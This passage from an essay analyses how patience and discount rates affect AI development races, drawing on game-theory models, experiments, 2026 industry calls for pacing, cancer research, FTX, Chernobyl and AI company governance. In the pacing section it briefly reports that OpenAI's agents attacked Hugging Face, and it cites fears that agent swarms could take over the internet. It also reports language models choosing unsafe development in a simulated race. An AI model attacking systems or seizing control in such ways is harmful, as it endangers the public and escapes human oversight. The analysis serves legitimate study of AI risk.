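So far we have assumed that each firm sees the other's progress at once. In practice, AI companies often use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice a broken promise for some time. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race unseen and build a lead that it keeps even after the rival starts racing too.

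In the middle region, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough, and patience matters even when the hazard is constant. If the hazard is 9% a year everywhere above the threshold, pacing can last with a lag of up to about 14 years when the firms discount at 15%, 6 years at 30%, and 2.4 years at 70%. The exact numbers mean little, since profits in this example grow by only 10% a year even in a race. But the pattern is the same as in the simple example of the two companies, where a cheater gains now and loses later.

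If the hazard is constant and above the upper cutoff, pacing can last no matter how long the lag is. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last. Between the cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research, because a firm has less reason to cheat when its rival would find out immediately.

All these results assume only two firms. A third that started later, or in another country, would also have to hold back. The results also assume that the firms cannot speed up safety research by spending more on it. If they could, they would have another reason to slow down.

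### When waiting gives no protection

Patience has no effect on racing in the December 2025 model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the risk of a shared catastrophe does not delay a launch. The first of two developers to launch wins the whole prize, but both suffer equally if the launch goes wrong.

Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion, a launch costs $100 billion, and it has a 50% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each developer $10 trillion. The expected results are:

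- for the developer that launches: 0.5 × $1 trillion − 0.5 × $10 trillion − $0.1 trillion = −$4.6 trillion
- for the one that lets its rival launch: −0.5 × $10 trillion = −$5 trillion

Launching carries a large expected loss, but letting the rival launch is $400 billion worse. If the catastrophe cost $100 trillion, both results would be far lower, but the difference would still be $400 billion. The paper calls the range of cases in which developers launch at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Discounting does not change which choice is better, because it shrinks both results by the same proportion.

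A developer that believes its own system is safer has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its launch would be 5 percentage points less likely to fail than its rival's, going first reduces its expected losses by another $500 billion. This reduction grows with the damage a failure would cause, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe makes the developer launch sooner.

The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh arises because the two models give developers different options. The preemption model assumes that if one developer waits, its rival will launch, so waiting protects nobody. If both could instead wait until a launch was 99% safe, and each then had an even chance of going first, each would expect to gain about $345 billion. The present value of that gain would depend on the discount rate, so patience would matter again. The paper defends its assumption on the grounds that the model describes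 a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. It contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive.

The two models also differ on the effects of openness. Outside checks make pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the preemption paper, they ease the pressure early in a race, but a developer that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

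The paper proposes sharing the prize to prevent this. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive 49.5% of it for neither side to have a reason to launch too early. The paper also proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. That would avoid having to collect damages after a catastrophe, but the ideal deposit would be $20 trillion, which the paper describes as impossible. A smaller deposit would still delay the launch somewhat.

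### How near the prize is

A developer's patience could have little effect in earlier models of AI races. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) how the wish to finish first can lead developers to give up safety. Each developer in their model decides only once, so rivals have no later round in which to reward restraint or punish cheating.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over many rounds. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast but can bring a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. A developer can always work safely, always work unsafely, or start safely and then copy its rival's last move. Developers gradually imitate whichever strategies do best.

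When the prize is near, unsafe developers take over unless consistently unsafe work has more than about a 78% chance of a setback. Developers as a group would do better playing safe once that chance is above 33%, so between 33% and about 78%, competition leads them to an outcome that is worse for all of them. When the prize is far off, the income from each round matters more than winning, and the safe and copying strategies do better.

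The length of the race depends on the technology, not on how patient the developers are. Believing that the prize is near can have the same effect as a short planning horizon. An owner prepared to wait fifty years may still race if it thinks someone will win in the next three.

### People and language models in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game for money. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs, and analyzed the choices of 338 participants. Each participant ran a company, and in every round the two rivals chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development.

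| Your choice | Points if the rival plays safe | Points if the rival plays unsafe | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 steps |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was nine. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. A winner, or a player who tied, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe.

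In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe would expect about 61 points each with the 10% maximum, 27 with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum. Mutual restraint therefore scored much better than mutual risk-taking in the two riskier groups, but a player could also gain by cheating. With the 60% maximum, a player who chose unsafe just once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize with less than a 7% chance of a setback.

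Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who liked risk would choose the unsafe option more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would switch to the unsafe option were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. People who chose the unsafe option in the first round also tended to choose it later.

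The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, being a step further ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. The researchers had not planned these tests, so a new experiment would need to confirm the results.

The imitation fits the idea that restraint depends on how rivals respond. However, the experiment does not test patience, because every group faced the same 20% chance of the race ending. Researchers could test it by giving one group a 5% chance and another 40%. A setback in the game also hurts only the player who suffers it, so there is no shared disaster. A player who loses the race faces no risk, which makes recklessness safer for someone who expects to lose.

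Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rates for seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. Individual people varied far more than copies of most models did.

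The best predictor of unsafe choices also differed among the models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% when in last place. When the instructions described its company's executive as willing to take large risks, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63%) than when in last place (50%).

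These results are weak evidence of how an AI system would reason in a real race. Pham and colleagues tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters changed its choices, even though the game was the same.

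### Agreeing on what to hold back from

Rivals have to agree on what restraint would consist of before they can enforce it, a step that models of repeated contests leave out. Fearon argues that almost every attempt at international cooperation starts with bargaining over terms and only then turns to enforcement. When rivals give more weight to the future, a deal is easier to enforce, but each side also bargains harder because the terms will last.

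The two companies described earlier each earn $8 billion a year while they race. Suppose they could agree to slow down, with one earning $11 billion a year and the other $9 billion. Either company would gain from accepting the worse terms today, but if it expects its rival to give in eventually, it may do better to hold out. Compared with accepting $9 billion a year now, it loses $1 billion in each year of waiting and gains $2 billion in each year afterward. At a discount rate of 5%, holding out is worthwhile if the rival will give in within about 22 years, but at 30% the limit falls to about four years.

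Two patient companies could therefore race for longer than two impatient ones, even though they would be better at keeping an agreement once they made it. Fearon suggests that this may explain the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the older theory, which expected rivals to cooperate more when the future mattered more to them. Patient rivals can still reach agreement. Each side holds out because it is unsure what the other would accept, so a clear standard or an outside authority that set the terms could shorten the delay.

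### The calls for pacing in 2026

AI companies began to discuss restraint openly in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that pacing does not mean stopping work on new models. It means giving companies enough time to make each one safe, and letting outsiders confirm that they have. He proposes three steps:

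- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this whether or not others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones.

The heads of rival companies quickly backed him. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed toward the "right path forward".

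Amodei based his case for slowing down on danger rather than patience. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he thought the hazard had risen, which can make pacing possible even if the firms' discount rates have not changed.

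This is some, but not strong, evidence against the preemption paper's prediction that a limited disaster will not slow the race, because a company gives up much less by supporting a slowdown than by slowing down. The promise to admit evaluators is more useful, since it could shorten the time a company can race unseen. But evaluators can report a broken promise only if the companies have made specific promises about speed.

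The leaders had not agreed on a plan. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Hassabis wanted an industry-wide body to test models before release, while Musk wanted competitors to review one another's models. Altman said he would welcome consistent federal requirements. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not deprive companies of their commercial advantage or the United States of its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a leader that paces lets its follower catch up. Fearon would expect patient rivals to hold out over questions like who keeps a lead and how large it is.

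Antitrust law may also hinder a joint slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought they could begin without one. On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies on the leaders' public statements of September 12 and also cites the employees' statement from July.

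The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. If the danger were above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff, slowing down independently might be enough, because a leader would gain by slowing even if its rival kept racing. If the danger is between the two cutoffs, a company will slow down only if it expects its rivals to do the same. Public statements are one of the few ways to create that expectation, and the plaintiffs are using them as evidence of an illegal agreement.

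## How a long horizon can add to the danger

Impatience prevents some harm, because people who want quick returns don't start projects that take decades. Patient people start such projects, which can produce weapons as well as vaccines. Someone who cares about the distant future also has more to gain from controlling it, and may take risks to gain that control which an impatient person would refuse.

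### Drugs that nobody developed

Some of the clearest evidence that companies avoid slow projects comes from cancer research. To sell a new cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. It can do this quickly if most of them would otherwise die within a year, but not if they would live for another decade. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) examined how much research each group of patients received.

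Two prostate cancer trials illustrate the difference. A biotechnology company paid for a 3-year trial in men whose cancer had spread, in which the drug extended life by 3.9 months. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for early-stage cancer.

Cancer trials between 1973 and 2011 followed the same pattern. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10% of whom survive for five years. Only about 6,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom survive that long. About 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

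These numbers could have innocent explanations. Early cancers may offer fewer scientific opportunities, and even a government would rather have a useful drug sooner. To test the first explanation, Budish and colleagues looked at leukemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence, so researchers don't have to wait to see how long patients live. At the same survival rate, these cancers had about twice as many trials as others, and researchers did not neglect the less deadly ones. Among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short anyway, blood cancers did not clearly have more trials than others, so the overall difference probably wasn't just because they are easier to study.

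The researchers found that groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than twenty years and had a known sponsor. About half the trials in the data had no recorded sponsor, but this would explain the difference between public and private funding only if sponsors were missing more often at some survival rates than at others.

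Besides impatience, patent terms are another possible reason. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before trials begin, so a long trial leaves little time to sell the drug under patent. Suppose a drug would earn $100 million a year from the end of its trial until the patent expires. The table shows the present value of those profits at the start of the trial, both with a 20-year patent and with one that never expires.

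| Discount rate and patent | 3-year trial | 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20-year patent | $1,023 million | $81 million |
| 10%, 20-year patent | $663 million | $34 million |
| 5%, permanent patent | $1,814 million | $873 million |
| 10%, permanent patent | $826 million | $198 million |

With a 20-year patent, even the company that discounts at 5% values the long project at less than a tenth of the short one. With a permanent patent, the company that discounts at 10% values the long project at about a quarter of the short one. In this example, the patent's 20-year limit discourages long trials more than impatience does. Budish and colleagues could not tell which mattered more in practice.

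Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, but for other cancers it improved mainly among the deadliest, according to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015). From this difference, Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, estimates that patients lost an average of 1.07 years of life to the delay, or 890,000 years in total for Americans diagnosed in 2003. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is worth $89 billion.

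Shorter horizons did harm in this case, because the drugs that were never developed would have saved lives. But a company that turns down an eighteen-year cancer trial would also turn down an eighteen-year project to build something dangerous, and investors with longer horizons would fund more projects of both kinds.

### Founders who started before there was a market

The founders of three leading AI companies described aims that were a long way from making money. DeepMind began in 2010, and Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, wrote that its goal from the start was to understand and recreate intelligence, a "long-term mission" that required research "over many years". The company reported its first annual profit for 2020.

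OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It began selling access to its language models in 2020. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to make powerful AI systems safer and easier to control, and Anthropic released the first version of Claude in 2023.

An investor who discounts at 30% needs almost $14 back in ten years for every dollar put in today, while one who discounts at 5% needs only $1.63. The less patient investor can still fund a very slow project if a more patient buyer is likely to come along. DeepMind's early investors included venture capitalists, who made their money when Google bought the company in 2014, six years before DeepMind reported a profit.

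The founders also had motives besides patience. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that if somebody was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic's founders also expected others to build powerful AI and wanted a company focused on safety to be among the leaders. People with these beliefs could have started a company even if they cared only about the next twenty years.

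Google and Facebook had also set up AI laboratories by 2013, partly to improve their existing products. The technology would probably have arrived without the three start-ups, though perhaps later. Their founders' statements are weak evidence of what drove them, since an inspiring mission helps a company recruit. The years of work without profit are better evidence that some people involved were willing to wait. All three start-ups later depended on investors or owners who wanted a return, so their present governance matters.

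### Whether only patient actors reach the largest scale

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) takes the link between patience and scale much further. It suggests that humans may have seen no sign of aliens because advanced civilizations are asleep until the universe gets colder.

A civilization might wait because computing can take less energy in colder surroundings. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. By waiting about 1.4 trillion years for space to cool, a civilization could do up to 10^30 times as much computing with the same energy. The gain would be worth the wait only if the civilization discounted the future at less than about 0.000000005% a year, or could hibernate and so hardly experience the delay.

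*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) disputes the physics and holds that aliens would not need to wait. But Sandberg and colleagues also argue, independently of that physics, that a civilization with a high discount rate may never attempt engineering on the scale of stars, or travel between them, because both take so long. If so, only patient civilizations would act on the largest scales, for example by reshaping a galaxy.

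Nobody has observed such a civilization, so the argument remains speculation. On Earth, impatient people have already changed the whole planet's climate through billions of decisions to burn fuel for heat, transport and profit. People who were not planning even ten years ahead made most of those decisions. Patience seems necessary for a huge project that brings no benefits until it is finished, but not for one that brings benefits at every step. AI has become more like the second kind since companies began selling it.

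### Fighting now to be secure later

Patience can help rivals keep promises, because a rival who cheats now has to deal with the other side later. But patience makes them less likely to keep promises if one fight could remove the other side for good.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, model two rivals who compete for a prize every year. They can share it, but then both must keep paying for weapons to protect their shares. If they fight, they destroy part of that year's prize, but the winner takes everything from then on and no longer needs weapons. In terms of a discount rate r, they fight if:

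yearly weapons spending by both sides / r > damage from the fight

Suppose two states together spend $100 billion a year on weapons against each other, and a war would end that spending but destroy $1 trillion. If they discount the future at 15% a year, ending the spending is worth $667 billion to them, less than the war would destroy, so they share what they are disputing. States with a longer horizon, discounting at 5%, would value the same saving at $2 trillion, so they fight, even though each may lose everything.

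McBride and Skaperdas tested this on 72 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Participants played in pairs and chose whether to share a prize or let a random draw decide who got it. Either player could force a draw. Sharing earned each player 20 points a round. After a draw, the winner earned 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and earned nothing after that.

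| Chance of another round | Average points from sharing | Average points from a draw | How often people chose the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% |

People were much more willing to fight when the winner could expect to keep the prize for longer. But when another round was possible, the draw had a higher average payoff for both players, so they were not sacrificing someone else for their own future. The experiment supports the model's reasoning about incentives, but provides little evidence about whether people would start a real war.

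Tingley, a political scientist at Harvard, found a similar effect in experiments where the players' bargaining strength changed over time. When players were more likely to meet again, they wasted more of what they could have shared. A player who expects to become weaker has reason to fight early, because the other player, once stronger, cannot be trusted to keep a generous promise.

A patient actor may also accept a greater risk of disaster to gain lasting control, but only if the reward comes late. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and could try for a monopoly worth $100 billion a year forever, but would be left with nothing if it failed. If the higher income started at once, the company would accept up to a 90% chance of failure at any discount rate, because discounting shrinks both incomes by the same proportion.

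Now suppose the attempt takes twenty years and earns nothing in the meantime. A company that discounts at 5% would accept up to a 73% chance of failure, while one that discounts at 10% would accept up to 33%. At 15%, it would not try at all. None of these figures includes the harm that the attempt or the monopoly would do to other people.

### When the same values call for caution

Longtermists, who think improving the far future is a moral priority, have a strong reply to the fear that their values encourage recklessness. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued in 2003 that safety should come before speed, even though he thought each year of delay in settling space would mean losing an enormous number of happy lives. If a good future would last a billion years, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of it.

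This is a good argument against hurrying for its own sake. It is less convincing to someone who fears that a rival will take control during the delay. Suppose a developer could launch a powerful AI system now with a 30% chance of destroying humanity's future. If it waits ten years, its own risk will fall to 10%, but there is a 40% chance that a rival will launch first, at a risk of 30%. Let w be how good the future would be under the rival, compared with a value of 1 under the developer. The expected results are:

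- launching now: 0.7
- waiting: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 × w = 0.54 + 0.28w

Waiting is better if w is above about 0.57. A developer should therefore wait if it thinks the rival would do nearly as well as itself, but launch if it thinks the rival's future would be worthless, even though launching has a 30% chance of ending everything. If waiting would not make its own system any safer, the developer should launch whenever w is below 1.

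The calculation does not include a discount rate. Two developers who care equally about the next million years could still choose differently because one is more confident in its own aims or less hopeful that safety research will succeed.

There are good reasons to be less confident, since people have often been wrong about what is good and an actor with permanent control could make its mistakes permanent. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that even a civilization with convincing reasons for its values might hedge by leaving room for others, especially if it had to settle its plans before it spread and could not renegotiate them later. A developer who took this seriously would put w closer to 1 and would have reason to avoid lasting control, even if it could gain that control safely.

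### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Critics of longtermism often cite Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He said he was making money to give it away. In the first half of 2022, his Future Fund committed more than $130 million to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay. About $8 billion of their deposits was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

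Most people value a second million dollars less than the first, so they would not bet everything they own on a slightly favorable coin toss. Bankman-Fried argued that someone who gives money away can do almost as much good with the second million, and should therefore care mainly about the average result. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would play, and would consider playing repeatedly.

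After ten rounds of double or nothing, the average result would be 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything was left would be only 0.12%. Accepting such bets shows indifference to risk, which is different from having a long horizon. Someone who expects to make many bets has more reason to be careful, because losing everything once means missing all the later ones. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, the stake on a 51–49 bet at even odds is only 2% of the bettor's money. Bankman-Fried had said publicly in 2020 that he would bet more than the Kelly amount.

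The fraud did not require a long horizon either. FTX let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, take customers' deposits. When cryptocurrency prices fell in mid-2022, Alameda repaid its lenders with this money, which the customers had not agreed to risk. Like Enron's executives, Bankman-Fried was covering an immediate shortage in the hope that later profits would make up for it.

Sam Bankman-Fried's moral views may still have made the fraud at FTX easier to justify. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into his utilitarian ethics. But it is hard to tell how sincere he was, because after FTX collapsed he told a journalist that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front.

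The bankruptcy managers later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth in November 2022. About $1.3 billion of that came from selling the stake in Anthropic. The judge compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins, and did not accept the recovery as an excuse.

FTX therefore suggests that a grand purpose can make someone's promises sound more trustworthy than they are, and that a person who wants to maximize the average result may gamble with other people's money. It is poor evidence that caring about the distant future makes people reckless.

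### The reactors at Chernobyl

Permanent institutions can also be careless without making a grand gamble, as the safety records of American public utilities suggest. The Soviet Union's RBMK reactor, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, is a far worse example. The state built these reactors to supply electricity for about thirty years and did not plan to sell them.

The RBMK reactor had two serious design flaws. In most reactors, water slows down the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In the RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons and the water absorbed some of them, so the reaction could speed up as the water turned to steam. The second flaw was in the control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction but had graphite sections attached to their lower ends. If operators had pulled the rods almost all the way out, pushing them back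 in could briefly increase the power at the bottom of the reactor.

Soviet engineers had warnings of both problems. In 1975, an RBMK near Leningrad suffered a damaging power surge, but operators at other plants learned little about it. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the problem with the control rods. The chief designers told other plants they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did.

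On April 26, 1986, the staff at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. They had let the reactor fall to very low power and withdrawn most of the control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. About thirty people died within months, and radioactive material spread across Europe.

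Soviet officials at first put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators, who had broken rules. In 1992, an international group of nuclear safety experts gave more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to act on earlier warnings.

Secrecy probably did the most damage. The operators could not protect themselves against a flaw that nobody had properly explained to them, and outside scientists could not press for repairs. Rivalry with the United States contributed indirectly. The RBMK design came from reactors that made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and the ministry that developed it had formed around the bomb program, where secrecy was normal.

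Career incentives mattered too. The plant's managers had accepted the fourth reactor as complete at the end of 1983, in time to meet that year's target, although they had not yet shown that the turbine could power the pumps. The 1986 test was another attempt to show this. A manager's bonus and reputation depended on the current year's plan, even though the Soviet state may have planned decades ahead. In that respect, the managers had a horizon much like that of an executive trying to meet an earnings forecast.

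A longer planning horizon would not have prevented the accident, because a state expecting thirty years of electricity already had good reason to repair the control rods. Within a few years of the explosion, the same government altered the rods, sped up the emergency shutdown and changed the fuel, and some RBMKs kept running into the 2020s. The government made these changes because the disaster had made the flaws impossible to hide or dismiss, not because it had become more patient.

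But the long-range plan may have made the flaws harder to admit. By 1986, about fifteen reactors of this type were operating and more were under construction, so an official who called the design unsafe would have been questioning the country's electricity supply for the next generation.

American companies also failed to pass on warnings. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island, where operators made the same mistake in 1979 and part of the reactor melted. State secrecy cannot explain that failure. But after the accident, investigators published what had gone wrong, and the industry set up an institute to share lessons between plants. Soviet officials faced no similar public pressure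 to learn from the surge at Leningrad.

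## Arrangements meant to give AI companies a longer view

Soviet officials could keep a flawed reactor running because nobody outside their hierarchy had the power to make them stop. Some AI companies have tried to give people who make no money from their products the power to stop them. Others have given founders enough votes to ignore impatient shareholders. These arrangements change how much investors can earn, what directors must put first, who elects the directors, or how much a falling share price hurts the people in charge.

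Several of these arrangements are aimed more at harm to outsiders than at short horizons. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which introduced the company's best-known safeguard, gives externalities as the main reason for it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports that, before going public, Anthropic also warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". A company that only wanted to look further ahead would not expect to sacrifice its owners' long-term financial interests.

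### Limiting what investors can earn

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and soon needed more money than donors would give. In 2019, its board moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, and limited investors' profits to a multiple of what they put in. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a notice advising every investor to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The first investors could still earn up to 100 times their money (Gadinis, 2026, lecture slides).

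A cap on returns makes investors more careful only when a gamble might pay more than the cap allows. Suppose investors put in $1 billion and can earn up to $100 billion. A careful plan is certain to make their stake worth $80 billion, while a reckless one has a 30% chance of making it worth $1 trillion and otherwise loses everything. Without the cap, the reckless plan is worth $300 billion on average. With the cap, it is worth $30 billion, so they prefer the careful plan. If the careful plan were worth only $8 billion and the reckless one offered a 30% chance of $100 billion, they would choose the reckless plan with or without the cap.

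A fixed cap on returns does not make investors more patient either. To investors who discount at 15% a year, a $100 billion payment is worth about $25 billion today if it comes in ten years and $6 billion if it comes in twenty. Waiting cannot raise the payment above the cap, so investors who expect to reach the cap want to reach it early.

OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation. The Japanese group SoftBank had made new funding conditional on a structure without a cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the company's value reached a set level. With a 26% stake, the foundation gained $26 billion from an extra $100 billion of value and the other shareholders gained the rest, whereas under the cap the nonprofit would have collected everything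 beyond the investors' limits.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed a different limit. An AI company would promise, well in advance, to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. An impatient company would find this promise easier to make. If it discounts at 15% a year, a 1% chance of owing $100 billion in twenty years has a present value of only about $61 million. For the same reason, the promise would hardly affect what the company does now.

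A windfall clause could ease a race by making victory less valuable, but it would have to take a very large share of the winnings. In the preemption paper's example, the winner gets $1 trillion and a launch costs $100 billion. A developer would have to give away 80% of the prize before letting its rival go first became as attractive as going first itself.

Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. At the November 2026 listing price, 5% of the company was worth about $75 billion. These pledges reduce what the founders can spend on themselves, but a founder who cares about the charities still gains when the share price rises, because there is more to give away.

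### What directors must put first

Directors of an ordinary company can sacrifice some profit for the public's benefit, but usually only if the sacrifice is modest or easy to overlook. Directors of a public benefit corporation have legal protection for larger sacrifices. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

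The law does not specify how directors should strike the balance. A director is protected from liability if the decision is informed, free of personal interest and not plainly unreasonable. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and at a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an AI system could sue the company for damages, but could not use this rule to challenge the directors' priorities.

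OpenAI's charter is much stricter about safety and security. When its directors make decisions on these matters, they may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware appear to have insisted on this clause before allowing the 2025 restructuring. Anthropic's directors have no equivalent instruction, so they could lawfully weigh lost revenue against a danger to the public.

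Researchers have found little evidence that becoming a benefit corporation changes what a company does. Haskell Murray checked about a hundred of them for *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) and found that fewer than one in ten had published the public benefit reports that state law required. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon found that venture capital funds were willing to back such companies. The funds may accept lower profits, or they may not expect the legal form to reduce profits.

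A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, started as one in Nevada in 2023 and became an ordinary company after about a year, according to Gadinis. OpenAI could not do this as easily, because its foundation can veto any change to the stated public benefit.

### Who elects the directors

Directors have more reason to fulfil a duty when they can lose their seats for neglecting it. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them. Holders of two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any year, and they cannot choose the replacements. The foundation's directors choose their successors, so they do not answer to investors.

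The weakness of OpenAI's structure is that the foundation's directors would largely be supervising themselves. When the structure began, all but one of them also sat on the company's board. Those on both boards included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

Anthropic separates the two groups more clearly. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, is one of them. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect directors but carries no right to dividends or any other part of the company's value. The trustees cannot sell the share, so they do not gain or lose money when Anthropic's price changes.

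Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would begin by electing one director out of five and eventually elect three. By the time of the listing, the board had seven seats:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | A general shareholder vote, in which the founders have 50.1% |
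| One | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |

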